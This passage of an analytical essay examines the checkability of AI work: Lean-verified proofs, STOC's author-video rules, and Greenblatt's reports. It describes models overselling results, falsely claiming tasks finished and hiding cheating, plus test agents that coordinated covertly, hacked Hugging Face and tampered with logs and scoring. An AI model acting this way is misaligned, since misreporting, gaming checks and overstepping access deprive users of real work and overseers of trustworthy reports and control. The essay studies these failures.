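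A success rate like this is excellent if failures are easy to discard. If people had to read 4,000 convincing manuscripts to find the good ones, the same model would be far less useful. The release doesn't show why the other attempts failed.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper.

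Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Lean's "natural numbers" include 0, so a programmer who uses them to write the theorem has accidentally made it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be harder to notice, because Lean would accept the proof.

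For about 38 of the 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did more. Xena has no reason to expect the results to fail the remaining checks, but as of November people had not done them systematically.

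Some statements are so long that checking them is a major task. The AI company Axiom had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. Its statement in Lean relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem from them.

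An individual may be unable even to run the checker. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the same mathematician's own computer ran out of memory processing it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Whether a task is checkable therefore depends partly on who is checking and what they can afford. Carlsmith allowed for this by counting large organisations with AI assistants as "people".

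### Does a checked result bring understanding with it?

Mathematicians can use a theorem once they know that it is true, but they usually have to understand why to extend it or adapt the method to another problem. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed their rules for 2027 because they feared that AI was separating knowledge that a theorem is true from understanding of why it is true.

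STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that people can now use AI to write a paper that solves an important open problem without themselves understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. They could probably not explain their result or suggest what to do next, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other. The committee also feared a flood of mediocre papers. It therefore limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work.

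The video has to last about 20 to 30 minutes and show that the authors understand their paper. They may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rules also let reviewers use AI to help check whether a proof is correct, but a person still has to show that they understand it.

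STOC's website lists 1,665 submissions for the 2027 conference. The two previous conferences each received about 800, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. This is good evidence that researchers are producing more papers, but it doesn't measure how many authors fail to understand their own work, because experts who use AI to write up more of their ideas would also raise the total.

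Even if an AI never conceals anything, it could have abilities that people can't use on their own because they don't understand them. Suppose a model proves a theorem with a new technique, and people can confirm every step but can't see the idea behind it. They can use the theorem, but only the model can apply the technique to other problems. They lose little as long as the model does this whenever they ask. If it stopped, or if they needed the technique for something they couldn't describe to it, they would have to rediscover the technique themselves.

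Better explanations would help, but nobody knows yet how good they could be. OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning alongside the 722 papers. It also promised clearer writing in future releases and funding for workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI. Mathematicians who work with Lean have a similar concern about computer-checked proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

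### Work that only looks finished

Much of the work people want AI to do can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that on tasks that are hard to check, AIs were learning to make their work look good faster than they were learning to do it well. He found that models oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

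In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it admitted that it had not.

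In another case, several AIs worked separately on improving a score, and he asked a model to combine their approaches. One approach got its apparent lead by blatant cheating. The model didn't flag this in its summary, and he wasted time on the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

These models would report the problems when asked, unlike a model that deliberately hides them. If the security model behaved like this, it would report six of the ten flaws and list the other four only if someone asked whether it had left any out. Direct questions were not completely reliable either. Greenblatt set up a system that let a model stop only after it declared that it had completed a checklist, and the model sometimes declared this falsely.

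Greenblatt found it useful to have a second AI review the first one's work. By tailoring prompts and reviews to the problem, he resolved roughly 80 per cent of one difficulty and 50 per cent of another. But reviewers sometimes believed misleading reports, even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. An attempt that involved cheating could look better than one that didn't, even when it accomplished less.

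If a reviewer prefers cheating to honest work, making more attempts raises the chance of choosing one that cheats. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10 per cent chance of cheating, and the reviewer always has this preference. The chance of choosing an attempt that cheats then rises from 10 per cent with one attempt to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, with ten. OpenAI, however, could benefit from thousands of attempts at mathematics because a good checker can throw out the bad ones. Greenblatt noticed more cheating when he used more AI labour on a task, including by choosing the best of several attempts.

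His evidence comes mainly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and from what other users told him. He often ran models for long periods without supervision, on tasks at the limit of their ability, and he expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He admits that he often couldn't tell whether a model was poorly motivated or lacked skill. He didn't measure how fast real and apparent usefulness were improving, so his comparison is an experienced user's impression.

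Anthropic's own assessments of the same models were much more favourable, and it later called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure it had. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt replies that Anthropic may be testing more typical tasks than his, and that it has been trying to improve its results on those particular measures. He also points out that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to. The two accounts could both be accurate if they describe different work. Anthropic has since released several newer models, and Greenblatt's examples may not apply to them.

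Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks about as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Companies lose customers when a model leaves a program unfinished, so they have a strong reason to fix that. They have less reason to fix its reasoning about how to align a superhuman successor, and it is much harder for them to tell whether they have succeeded.

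He suspects the models have a mix of habits that training rewarded because the graders couldn't tell good work from work that looked good. He doesn't think the models have coherent goals of their own or are deliberately sabotaging anyone's work. Their behavior resembles that of Christiano's score-seeking policy but is less consistent. It still makes safety harder to achieve, because if a model gives safety researchers only part of the help it could, they need a more capable model to get the same help, and that model could do more damage if it were misaligned.

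### Agents that got round the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Because Greenblatt took part in the investigation, it is not fully independent evidence for his broader view.

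Within four hours, the agents had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

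The incident shows that a large group of agents can organise itself, keep up a project for days, and break into an outside company's systems to serve an aim the agents' developers didn't have. That is misaligned behaviour by the definition used here, but the aim came from the test. Nothing in these findings suggests that the agents wanted money, freedom or influence for later use. The findings are therefore better evidence of agents pursuing a score by unwanted means than of an AI with lasting goals of its own.

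The incident isn't clear evidence of a gap either. OpenAI was deliberately testing the agents' hacking skills and could presumably have asked them to cooperate, but it had failed to predict how they would use these skills. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. Her concern is reasonable even if the agents' motive was narrow, because a more capable group with an equally narrow motive could do more harm and might hide it better.

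AIs also break rules in less dramatic ways. On difficult tasks they sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, change settings, delete files or cross security boundaries, according to Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research. Anthropic calls this "overeagerness". Greenblatt had seen only a little of it himself, and the main reports are in Anthropic's published documents about its own models.

A model that gets around an obstacle to finish a job is failing to respect limits, and again it doesn't need a goal beyond the job to do this. Greenblatt suspects that this behavior and the overselling have related causes, since in both the model puts apparent success ahead of what its user wanted.

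Researchers could test whether agents like these have goals of their own by changing the task and seeing which behavior persists. An agent that cares only about a score should lose interest in the scoring system when there is no score to gain. If an agent kept trying to secure access or influence across unrelated tasks, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting aim. But the difference between these two kinds of agent could shrink over time. Greenblatt worries that if companies train models on longer real-world projects, the models could come to pursue apparent success over longer periods, and some might eventually seize control as the most reliable way to get it.

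### Discoveries that attackers could use

An attack that recovers a secret key is easy to check by running it, but anyone else who has the attack can run it too. Anthropic could publish demonstration code for the HAWK attack in July because nobody had deployed HAWK. Its researchers asked what people should do if a model found a weakness in a system that the world already relied on.

Even with HAWK, Anthropic didn't publish straight away. It told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave US government and industry partners advance copies of its results. A weakness in a system already in use would call for much more caution, and Anthropic expected that academics, governments and companies would all have to help decide how to handle one.

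Secrecy can keep a discovery from human attackers, but it doesn't separate what developers gain from an AI from what the AI could use for its own goals. A model that has found a weakness once can probably find it again, even if it has no access to the document that describes it.

Companies also have models that the public can't use. An internal research version of Claude explained the curve seeds, and the 722 mathematics papers came from an internal model that OpenAI was still "working to responsibly release" in October. Anyone who judged by public models alone that month would probably have underestimated what AI could do.

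Keeping a model internal limits what outsiders can do with it, but doesn't make a misaligned model safe. A model that does a company's own research may have access to the systems used to train its successors. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not working for customers.
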